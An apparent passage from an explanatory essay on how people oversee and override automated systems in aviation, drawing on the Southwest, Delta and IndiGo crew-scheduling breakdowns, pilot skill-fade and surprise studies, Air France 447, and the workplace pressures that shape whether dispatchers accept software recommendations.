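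In practice, the problem is worse because the backlog creates new cases. When nobody finds a crew in time, the airline has to cancel the flight, which strands other crews. Suppose schedulers can clear 200 cases an hour, and each hour brings the usual 150 new cases plus another 5% of the backlog. With a backlog of 900, 195 cases arrive in an hour and the schedulers slowly catch up, but with a backlog of 1,200, 210 arrive and they fall further behind. The tipping point is 1,000 cases, above which the schedulers cannot recover without working faster.

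While the software still works, schedulers have time to override some of its recommendations. If it proposes solutions to all 1,200 cases and the schedulers reject one in ten, they have 120 cases to solve by hand. At 12 minutes per case, that is 36 minutes of work for each of 40 schedulers, plus the time they spend deciding which solutions to reject.

### Three airlines that fell behind

Southwest, Delta and IndiGo each cancelled thousands of flights after losing control of their crew schedules. The software, the data on where crews were and the supply of spare staff failed to different degrees.

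| | Software | Data on crews | Spare people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, December 2022 | Kept running but could not repair assignments already in the past | Out of date and sometimes wrong | Enough, but often in the wrong place |
| Delta, July 2024 | Crew tracker failed, then could not keep up | Largely missing at first | Enough, according to Delta |
| IndiGo, December 2025 | Regulator found deficiencies | No published finding | Too few in reserve |

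### Southwest, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached Denver on December 21, 2022. Southwest cancelled almost all its flights there until the morning of December 23, and almost all its flights at Chicago Midway from midday on December 22 through the end of December 23. The airline's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told the US Senate that a quarter of its flight crews were based at those two airports (*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023). Most crews worked three-day pairings, so when a crew could not leave Denver on the first day, its flights elsewhere on the second and third days had no crew.

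Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure. As the storm moved east, the airline began cancelling them at short notice, and schedulers had to discard their plans for the next day.

GE's crew recovery program repaired the schedules of individual crew members, then used those people and reserves to cover flights. On an investor call transcribed by MarketBeat, Watterson said the program could not repair a person's schedule once their next assignment had begun. Until somebody corrected that schedule by hand, the program also could not use the person to cover another flight. *Three Months Later, Southwest Has an Action Plan*, on the airline blog Cranky Flier, says that by the time the system caught up, it treated the problems as past and did not solve them.

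Every late repair therefore left the program with one fewer person who might have been free to fly. That left more flights uncovered, which led to more cancellations and more repairs.

In testimony also titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Casey Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, said that schedulers switched to matching crews with aircraft using pencil and paper. The records had the wrong locations for some crews, so schedulers had to find out by telephone where they were, while crews waited on hold for hours to report their position. The union had reasons to stress management's failures, since it had been warning about the scheduling system for years and was negotiating a new contract. But Watterson also said that manual work could not keep up with the changes.

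Southwest and the union agreed that there were enough pilots. Between 1,000 and 2,500 of them travelled as passengers each day, by Murray's count, and one spent five days at work without flying. Southwest cancelled some flights with qualified pilots sitting in the cabin because it could not reassign them to those flights.

Murray pointed out that other airlines used the same GE product during the storm without trouble, and blamed Southwest's outdated processes. However, Southwest Airlines (2023) reported that GE had built the upgrade for other airlines too. That suggests the gap was in the product, and that the other airlines never fell far enough behind to run into it.

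Overriding the program would not have helped the schedulers, because it had no proposal for the broken schedules and they already had complete manual control. On December 26, managers decided to cancel about two thirds of the next three days' flights, which cut the schedule to about 1,500 departures a day from a holiday peak of around 4,000. That let crews and aircraft get back into position, and the airline resumed a normal schedule on December 30.

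Murray called this cutting "with an axe". Southwest cancelled every flight that looked uncrewed without having dispatchers check which crews were available, and this separated more crews from their aircraft. Both accounts can be right. In the invented example, a large cut might create 600 extra cases immediately but reduce new ones to 50 an hour. The backlog would then be 1,800 cases and shrink by 150 an hour, so the schedulers would clear it in 12 hours instead of 24. Making the cut two days earlier might have stopped the backlog from growing, but managers would have had to give up thousands of flights they still hoped to operate.

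Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The department imposed the penalty for poor customer service, late or missing flight notices and slow refunds. The $140 million comprised $35 million for the Treasury, a $72 million offset for vouchers for future passengers, and a $33 million credit for frequent-flyer points already issued. The department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding, so the penalty is not an official judgement on the crew software.

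Two years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) excused Southwest from paying the last $11 million. It credited the airline with investing $112.4 million in its operations centre, including programs for aircraft and crew recovery. The department attributed Southwest's better results to this spending. In the first nine months of 2025, the airline ranked third of ten for both punctuality and completing its flights, up from sixth and eighth respectively in 2022.

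The rankings are weak evidence that the fix to the crew software helped, because Southwest already ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before the fix was in place. It went live on February 10, the day after Watterson promised it to Senator Maria Cantwell in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). A better test would be how quickly the airline recovers from another storm that closes two of its largest bases.

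### Delta, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). Other airlines recovered much faster. By late Monday morning, the fourth day, United had cancelled only 17 of that day's flights (Fortune, 2024).

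*Why Delta was hit so hard by the global IT outage* (Yamanouchi, 2024) reports that Delta restarted most of its Windows programs in time for its first flight from Atlanta at about 7:30 on the Friday morning. But restarting the crew tracker did not update its records. The tracker had more than 2,000 items waiting for correction, and Delta built extra copies of the system on Friday and Saturday to work through them. Bastian told customers that a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes (*An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian*).

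Delta had crews available, and Delta Air Lines' *Delta people working 24/7 to restore operation, support customers* described them as "fully staffed". But the airline did not know where they were, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*. Delta's account warrants some caution, because the airline was seeking at least $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft and had a reason to emphasize the outage over weaknesses in its own systems.

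Crews who were present used up their working hours waiting because the airline was missing information. One passenger told Yamanouchi that a pilot had sat on the aircraft for ten hours while Delta looked for flight attendants. By the time they arrived, the pilot had reached the duty limit, and Delta cancelled the flight. It then lacked that crew and aircraft for their later flights too.

By July 23, the backlog in the crew tracker had fallen by 75% in 36 hours, according to Delta Air Lines' *Delta teams make progress to restore operation*. If the backlog started at about 2,000 items, it shrank by an average of roughly 42 an hour.

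To override the software, the central schedulers would have needed the same information it lacked. Staff at an airport might have made a better decision about a single flight, since they could see a captain and two flight attendants at the gate. But they would also have needed to know how long each person could legally keep working, and which later flight would lose its crew as a result.

### IndiGo, December 2025

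India introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty and rest in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025. IndiGo, the country's largest airline, had assured the government that it was ready, according to a ministry answer published by the Parliament of India. Between December 3 and 5, the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 (Business Today, 2026). Cancellations from December 1 to 9 exceeded 4,200 (Patel, 2025, *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*).

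India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in software support, and weak management and operational control, The Tribune reported. IndiGo had built rosters to get as much duty as possible out of its crews, leaving little margin for recovery. The cheaper plan in the six-flight example carries the same risk on a far smaller scale, because a roster can follow every rule and still leave nobody free when one crew is late.

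The regulator's full report is confidential, and its published findings do not explain what was wrong with the software. It could have misapplied the new limits, responded too slowly to disruption, or worked as its planners intended, but with too few reserves.

Reports also differ on whether IndiGo was short of pilots. According to The Free Press Journal, its pilot count fell 7%, from 5,463 in March to about 5,085 in December, and the airline underestimated the crew buffer it needed by nearly 15%. ASL India, a much weaker source, described a separate government review that found a surplus of pilots and blamed the rostering. An airline can have enough pilots for an average day and still have too few rested ones in the right city on a particular night. IndiGo acknowledged that poor roster planning was the main cause of the cancellations, according to GDN Online's *IndiGo fined $2.45m over mass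 flight cancellations*.

By December, a scheduler could achieve very little by overriding the software. If no rested pilot was available, rejecting the proposed assignment left the flight without a crew. The scheduler had no power to waive the rest rules, but the regulator did, and it temporarily relaxed some of the new limits for IndiGo.

Overriding would have been useful months earlier, when planners could have added reserves or sold fewer flights. Either step would have looked inefficient until the new limits took effect. In the United States, the government sets no minimum for airlines' reserves, as Paul Hudson of the passenger group Flyers' Rights told Cantwell's hearing.

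The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.45 million. The fine included 18 million rupees for rule violations and 3 million for each of 68 days, according to India's public broadcaster, News On AIR (2026). The Wire reported that the regulator also demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it would release as the airline improved its staffing plans, digital systems and oversight.

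IndiGo later offered commitments to settle a competition case. In the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026), the airline called the disruption a "one-off event" with partly unforeseen causes and said the DGCA had concluded the same. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's published findings, which describe failures in planning and management. IndiGo promised a crisis group to spot problems early, but its special measures for adjusting its network apply only after it has cancelled more than 30% of a day's planned capacity for reasons within its control. By then, a backlog like Southwest's could already be self-reinforcing.

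### Whether changing an optimised plan improves it

None of these three airlines has published data on how often schedulers changed a proposed assignment and how the changed assignments turned out. The closest evidence comes from other work in which people handle a stream of computer-made plans under time pressure.

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Jiankun Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower. Some workers had better information than the algorithm, while others took a larger box because they found its solution too hard to carry out exactly.

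The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and to suggest one from the start. In a randomised experiment, this reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The designers had learned from the overrides where their plans were impractical, even though the overrides slowed packing.

A crew scheduler may override the software because they have better information or because its recommendation is hard to carry out. The scheduler may know, for example, that a reserve captain has just called in sick. A scheduler may also reject a chain of eight reassignments in favour of a simple swap because the chain is harder to complete. If each person has a 90% chance of answering the phone in time, all eight will answer only 43% of the time, while a swap between two people will work 81% of the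 time. The chain may be the worse choice even if the software estimates that it costs less, unless that estimate includes the risk that someone doesn't answer.

Schedulers with a backlog also decide which case to take next. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Maria Ibanez and colleagues, 2018) examines a similar choice among doctors reading medical scans. The doctors could take scans out of order, and often chose ones that looked quick or resembled the last one. This made them slower overall, though experienced doctors slowed down less. Taking the easy cases first could do even more harm in crew scheduling, because a difficult case may involve a flight that leaves in an hour.

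In crew recovery, one decision can disrupt later flights, whereas a mistake in packing a box or reading a scan does not usually spoil the next one. A scheduler who saves tonight's flight to Phoenix may cause tomorrow morning's flight to Denver to be cancelled, but tonight's figures would include only the saved flight. To find out whether its schedulers' changes helped, an airline would have to follow each change through the following days and count both the flights it saved and the flights that lost a crew because of it. The airline would then have to simulate the assignment the scheduler rejected, using what the software knew at the time.

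## Training and practice for taking over

When Southwest's crew scheduling program could not repair broken schedules during a holiday storm, the airline's schedulers had to use pencil and paper. Anyone who takes over from a machine faces a similar problem, because the need usually comes without notice and in work the machine has been doing for months or years.

To take over, operators have to know how the system can fail, recognise a failure they don't expect, and do the task by hand. A person can be good at one of these and poor at another. The Lion Air pilots could fly a 737 by hand, but their manuals did not explain MCAS.

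### Which skills fade

In 1971, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and calculating in their heads.

Airline pilots fly all the time, but they lose practice at flying manually when they watch computers do the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, the pilots steered well without either, straying from an assigned course only once in 48 assignments on arrival.

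The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but four then failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had lost the habit of checking where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

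In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made three instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
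| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False airspeed everywhere | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and most eventually worked out what it was, but often too late to prevent the consequences. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning between 4 and 13 times. An operator who takes that long to find the cause may have no time left to override.

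During the flights, an experimenter also asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. The correlation could also arise if less able pilots are more easily distracted.

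The experiment has other limits. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so some may never have been better at diagnosing failures than they were in the experiment. The copilot was also told not to point out problems, which a real colleague would do. It is still uncomfortable that the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest.

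### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

An earlier experiment may explain why. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes how Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active 747 pilots on simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies took the form they knew from training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Geven attributed this to routine drills, which never make pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms.

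In that experiment, both the event and the pilots' expectations changed. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) changed only the expectations. They taught 20 airline pilots a standard stall recovery, let them practise it, and then put each pilot through the same stall twice, once when the pilot knew it was coming and once as a surprise. In the surprise stall, the pilot was looking down to rate their motion sickness when the airspeed fell by 75 knots, believing that the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement.

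| Recovery step | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the nose down before anything else | 16 | 6 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Answered the stall warning promptly and did not set it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

Pilots took an average of 2.0 seconds to respond when they expected the stall and 4.1 seconds when they did not. An extra 2.1 seconds would use up all the spare time a pilot has to respond to a TCAS command just below 5,000 feet, though a traffic advisory normally makes the command less surprising.

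Part of the delay probably came from pilots having to look up again, as Landman and colleagues acknowledge. Distraction explains less well why ten pilots did something else first when they knew to push the nose down. But many pilots also missed steps when they expected the stall, so the practice had not made them proficient. Better-trained pilots might have coped better with surprise. All 20 pilots recovered safely both times, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more altitude when surprised.

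### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls of the A330. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the computers rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode without a hard stall limit. The system was reacting as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the copilots had no reason to expect that they would have to take over.

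The pilots needed to do very little to keep the A330 steady. According to the BEA, the French investigators, an aircraft in that mode stays almost level without forward or backward stick movement. The copilot who was flying had to make small corrections to keep the wings level, and the engines needed somewhat more thrust. Instead, the copilot moved the stick almost from one side to the other and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

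At that altitude, an airliner can climb that fast only by losing speed. Without drag or thrust, an aircraft that starts at 460 knots and climbs 3,000 feet would slow to about 380 knots. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so the wing would produce about a third less lift at the same angle to the air. To hold the aircraft up, the wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle, which brings it closer to a stall.

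The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The BEA could only infer what they were thinking. The copilot flying seems to have feared going too fast, and reduced thrust, then applied full thrust, perhaps because of the stall warning. He may not have realised that the computers had dropped the stall protection, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

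The flight director may have made matters worse. At times it displayed nose-up commands, which the copilot may have taken as a reason to disbelieve the stall warning. Neither copilot called for the procedure that would have had them switch the flight director off. In Casner and colleagues' altimeter test, 12 of the 16 pilots made the opposite mistake, ignoring the flight director and following a faulty altimeter. A general rule to trust the flight director, or to distrust it, would have failed in one case or the other, so pilots need to know what data it is using.

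The crew had the authority they needed and working controls, and pushing the nose down early enough would have prevented the stall. But within about two minutes the air was meeting the wing at around 40 degrees, and the BEA thought that by then even a determined crew who understood the situation might not have recovered. The captain returned to a falling aircraft, confusing intermittent alarms and two colleagues who said they had tried everything. All 228 people on board died. The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the copilots had never understood that they were in a stall, according to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012).

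AVweb reports that neither Air France copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls, but at around 10,000 feet, where the speed falls a long way before the stall warning sounds. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal speed and the warning is very small. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, so the knowledge they lacked was available in writing.

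That September, Airbus recommended that crews practise high-altitude flying and unreliable airspeed at their next simulator training. In April 2017, a Qantas 747 set off repeated stall warnings while entering a holding pattern near Hong Kong, and the aircraft's oscillations caused minor injuries. Australian investigators at the ATSB found in *In-flight upset involving Boeing 747-438, VH-OJU, 110 km south-east of Hong Kong* that the airline had given crews limited guidance on recovering from a stall at high altitude or with engine power above idle, which had limited their ability to maintain the handling skills they needed. Qantas then added more complex stall recoveries to its recurrent training, according to the ATSB's *Training for complex stall warning recovery events* (2019).

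### What simulators cannot reproduce

Pilots in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. The BEA concluded that this familiarity removes most of the startle, and with it the chance to learn how a frightened crew works together. Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening, while surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what they see. Simulators can produce surprise fairly well. In a study by Landman and colleagues, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for an unexpected stall and 1.4 for an expected one. Their anxiety barely differed, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute both times.

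Earlier work suggests that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to a researcher's summary reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. David Woods, a professor who has studied people and complex machines for more than 40 years, observes that pilots tend to react faster in simulators than in flight. A response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in the air, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*. Designers who rely on simulator reaction times may be allowing pilots too little time, even if they include all the alarms that Boeing left out of its MCAS tests.

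Simulator sessions also cannot easily cover the variety of real failures. Blocked probes can produce a burst of alarms and messages or just two speed readings that disagree, and crews had trained on the second, simpler version. Instructors could add more versions, but Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, argue that airlines cannot train for every unexpected event. They want pilots to learn to solve problems flexibly as well as to follow checklists.

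### Whether unpredictable practice helps

Researchers in the Netherlands compared predictable practice with more varied, less predictable practice. They divided 20 airline pilots into two equal groups and had them practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Most of the pilots had little experience of controlling this type of aircraft under these conditions. One group knew what would fail and repeated each failure several times before moving on. The other group met the failures in mixed order, with changing details and less warning. Both groups flew 14 practice runs and spent about the same time at the controls.

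The final test combined an engine that gradually lost power with a failing rudder, at an unfamiliar airport in a crosswind. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control. During practice, the unpredictable group had taken longer to identify some of the failures, so an instructor judging by those sessions might have preferred predictable practice, even though it prepared pilots less well for the test.

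The researchers also gave both groups a false airspeed reading, which neither had practised, and the groups did about equally well. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft rather than how to handle surprises in general, although groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest general benefit. The test came right after practice, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

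### What the rules require and what the FAA advises

US airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, stall recovery, upset recovery, takeoff with an engine failure, and flight without reliable airspeed. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, November 2022) recommends much more, but it is guidance, and airlines may meet the training rules in other ways.

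The FAA starts from the principle that each pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, whatever automation it has. It advises airlines to:

- encourage pilots to hand-fly on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure and arrival
- let them practise with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle switched off
- leave the decision to the captain, who should weigh the weather, traffic, fatigue, crew experience and condition of the aircraft
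- avoid blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night, and avoid monthly quotas without scientific evidence for them
- make sure that pilots on long flights with extra crew also get time at the controls

The FAA also wants unexpected exercises in the simulator, because pilots know the standard ones so well that their performance on them doesn't measure underlying skill. One example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic throttle or help from a controller.

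The advice on simulators fits the experimental evidence better than the advice on ordinary flights. Hand-flying mainly exercises steering, the skill that Casner and colleagues found pilots kept best. A pilot who follows the flight director by hand practises moving the controls but not deciding where the aircraft should go, and Casner and colleagues doubted that this maintains even instrument scanning skills. The FAA's definition of manual flight also includes flying without the flight director, moving map or flight management system. To follow the evidence, an airline would ensure that its pilots sometimes practised flying without these aids.

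The FAA based its guidelines on studies of accidents and incidents in which pilots had managed the flight path badly. Those studies are good evidence that the problem exists but much weaker evidence that the guidelines solve it. A better test would be to see how pilots handle an unfamiliar failure before their airline changes its policy, and a different one a year or two later.

### Controllers without their tools

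A controller's manual work is nearly all mental: remembering what each aircraft is cleared to do, picturing where the paths cross and planning the next instruction. If controllers lose skills the way pilots do, these skills are the most likely to fade when software detects and resolves conflicts for them.

The international air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, predicts in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) that controllers will lose skill wherever tools take over conflict management without keeping them engaged. It criticises designs in which automation does the routine work and leaves people the rare, complicated cases, because they then have the least practice when they need it most. It wants controllers to stay involved in the main decisions and to have clear fallback procedures and training for partial failures.

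IFATCA is a professional body with an interest in keeping controllers in charge, and it offers no measurements of skill loss to support this judgement. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiments show controllers relying on a tool during a simulation, but they do not show skills fading over months. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test controllers before a tool was introduced and retest them without it a year later.

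*ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) sets out IFATCA's policy that controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely if their tools fail. It also calls for a risk assessment of whether controllers could step in, given the traffic and the backup systems. European licensing rules already require refresher training in abnormal and emergency situations, including degraded ones. Units can meet that requirement in a simulator by switching off the conflict alert or the conflict probe partway through an exercise and having the controller continue without it.

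The skill controllers need to take over depends on how much traffic the tool has allowed into the sector. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller can handle 18 aircraft with the tool and 12 without it, and that each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector. When the sector holds 18 aircraft, they leave at a rate of 1.5 per minute. If the tool fails then and neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic at once, the controller is overloaded for 4 minutes. If lack of practice has reduced the controller's unaided limit to 9, the overload lasts 6 minutes. With that lower limit, it lasts 12 minutes if the neighbours can only halve the flow. Practising without the tool on a quiet night would not prepare a controller for these overloads.

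### Whether practice is worth the risk

One objection to practicing manual flying on real flights is that people make more mistakes than autopilots. Casner and colleagues' results give this some support, although the differences were not statistically significant. On arrival, pilots missed 8% of their speed assignments with the autopilot on and 23% when steering by hand with the flight director. For altitude assignments, the figures were 2% and 10%. Hand-flying also gives the other pilot more to watch, and simulator time costs money.

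Defenders of practice reply that pilots can choose when to take this risk. A captain can hand-fly in good weather and light traffic, with a working autopilot to switch back on, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to take over at night, near turbulence and without reliable airspeed. Pilots can also usually recover from small errors made during practice. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, the few pilots who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

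The disagreement depends on whether practice prevents more accidents than it causes. As a rough calculation, suppose a pilot hand-flies 50 extra arrivals a year, and each adds a one in 10 million chance of an accident. The added risk is one in 200,000 a year, or one in 20,000 over ten years. If the pilot unexpectedly has to take over from the automation in a difficult situation once in those ten years, practice improves safety overall if it reduces the chance of a fatal mistake in that situation by more than one in 20,000. That seems easy to achieve, but both the added risk and the benefit are guesses, and a pilot who practises only steering may get little of the benefit.

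Pilots can do some of the practice without hand-flying. Casner and colleagues suggest using computer-based simulators for navigation and diagnosis, which cost far less than a full cockpit simulator. Pilots can also work out when to begin a descent themselves and compare their answer with the computer's, as standard procedures already call for. This adds almost no risk, but it depends on pilots continuing to check a computer that is nearly always right. Casner and colleagues were unsure whether training could make people much better at that.

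## What employers permit, measure and punish

A well-trained operator with time to decide and working controls may still accept a recommendation they doubt, because refusing it could mean extra work, an argument with a manager or blame if things go wrong. The law leaves many of these consequences to employers. The FAA, for example, lets a captain refuse to extend a duty period but does not stop the airline from disciplining the captain for refusing.

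### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss may have formal authority to choose between projects, but if only a subordinate has studied them, the subordinate has real authority. The boss will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the subordinate's choice is normally at least tolerable.

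In one model, the boss learns enough to choose with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, the boss decides. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, the subordinate's proposal goes through.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but the same arithmetic applies when the boss is a dispatcher and the subordinate is a route program. If the dispatcher has time to study 30% of flights and the program has a proposal for all of them, the program in effect decides the other 70%, even though the dispatcher could legally refuse every proposal.

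Operators also have less real authority when refusing a recommendation has unpleasant consequences for them. In the earlier storm example, meeting the storm was 50 times as bad as taking the detour, so the detour was worth taking whenever the chance of a storm exceeded 2%. Suppose each detour also leads to an argument with a manager, which the dispatcher dreads as much as four wasted detours. The dispatcher will now take the detour only if the chance of a storm exceeds 10%. If the chance is 5%, the dispatcher will keep the flight on its original route, although nobody has forbidden the detour.

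An employer can raise that cost in several ways, sometimes without meaning to.

| Channel | Why the operator might hesitate to refuse |
|---|---|
| Performance targets | A cautious detour worsens the operator's figures for fuel or punctuality |
| Justification | The operator has to explain a refusal but not an acceptance |
| Workload | The operator has to find another solution while other work waits |
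| Discipline | A manager may treat the refusal as disobedience |
| Liability | After an accident, a court may ask why the operator ignored the advice |

Employers can also encourage operators to reject automated recommendations. An employer that punishes air traffic controllers whenever aircraft come too close together, but ignores wasted fuel, gives them a reason to reject recommendations that save fuel but leave less space between aircraft.

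### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

In the clearest documented case of an airline pressuring a crew over a decision, the pressure came from people rather than software. On January 31, 2000, the stabilizer jammed on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta to San Francisco with 88 people on board. The pilots discussed the problem by radio with the airline's dispatchers and mechanics, and the captain wanted to divert to Los Angeles.

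According to the cockpit recording, a dispatcher replied that the airline would of course land in Los Angeles for safety reasons, but that traffic restrictions would probably delay the aircraft there by an hour to an hour and a half. The captain objected to hearing about traffic flow and worried about flying past suitable airports. The crew chose Los Angeles anyway. As they prepared to land, the mechanism that held the stabilizer failed completely, and the aircraft dived into the Pacific, killing everyone on board.

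The NTSB's 2002 report attributed the crash to worn threads in that mechanism, which the airline had not lubricated well enough. It called the decision to divert prudent and found that dispatch staff appeared to have tried to persuade the crew to continue to San Francisco. The pressure did not change where the crew decided to land, so the accident is good evidence that such pressure exists, but not that it caused the crash.

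The NTSB recommended that FAA inspectors check whether airlines' dispatch and maintenance staff were properly supporting pilots with a dangerous malfunction. It also recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), a revision of guidance first issued in 2010, cites both recommendations.

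The guidance advises airlines to separate business management clearly from control of flights. Business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher, and other departments should not interfere with their emergency authority. Because an emergency greatly increases a dispatcher's workload, the FAA also wants airlines to have procedures for passing the dispatcher's other flights to a colleague. Having fewer flights could also make a refusal easier by giving the dispatcher more time to work out an alternative. Airlines may comply with the underlying regulations in other ways.

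The departments the FAA had in mind, such as marketing and finance, can also influence a dispatcher through software. If an airline sets its route program to assign a high cost to delay, the recommendations will favour punctuality without anyone having to call the dispatcher. This pressure is harder to investigate afterwards, because the cockpit recorder captures radio calls but not how heavily the program weighs delay.

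### Dispatchers who refused Flyways' advice

Two decades later, dispatchers at the same airline were free to refuse a program's advice and often did. Alaska Airlines tested the Flyways route software for six months before adopting it in 2021. According to the company statement in Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*, Flyways found a way to save distance and fuel on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32%. It is unclear from the wording whether that means 32% of the flights or of the recommendations.

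Later that year, Pasha Saleh, who was responsible for innovation in the airline's flight operations, said that dispatchers took the advice about half the time, according to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*. Dispatchers may have come to trust the program more, or the rate may not have changed. If the 32% is a share of all mainline flights, it is half of the 64% for which the program had a suggestion, which matches Saleh's estimate. If it is a share of the recommendations, dispatchers changed only about 20% of flights during the trial.

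On either reading, dispatchers rejected at least half of the recommendations, and the airline still signed a multi-year contract for the software. This is good evidence that dispatchers were really allowed to refuse, but it does not show whether individual dispatchers faced consequences for refusing, or whether they were right to refuse.

The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the program displays. Suppose dispatchers accept 80% of suggestions that save at least ten minutes and 30% of those that save less. If the program shows 20 large savings and 80 small ones, they accept 40 out of 100. If its designers hide the small ones, the rate doubles to 80%, even though the dispatchers and the quality of the routes are unchanged.

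An acceptance rate becomes even less informative if managers make it a target. Dispatchers could reach the target by approving suggestions that make little difference, or by no longer checking the doubtful ones.

When a dispatcher rejects a route, Flyways prompts them for an explanation to help improve the program, Travel Weekly reports. The article doesn't mention a similar prompt after an acceptance. Explaining a rejection may take only seconds, but on a stormy day with many flights to plan, even that encourages dispatchers to accept. The airline could reduce this bias by also asking for reasons after a random sample of acceptances. The answers might also show which recommendations dispatchers had approved without checking.

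The way Alaska introduced Flyways probably helped dispatchers keep their own judgement. They still analysed each flight and chose a plan, and Flyways alerted them only if it found a more efficient one. They could then compare its route with one they already understood.

Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations, told NPR in a 2026 story republished by OPB that the dispatchers' early wariness faded relatively quickly once they saw the results. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said the difficulty was habit, because some users had worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years and now had to make decisions based on a prediction.

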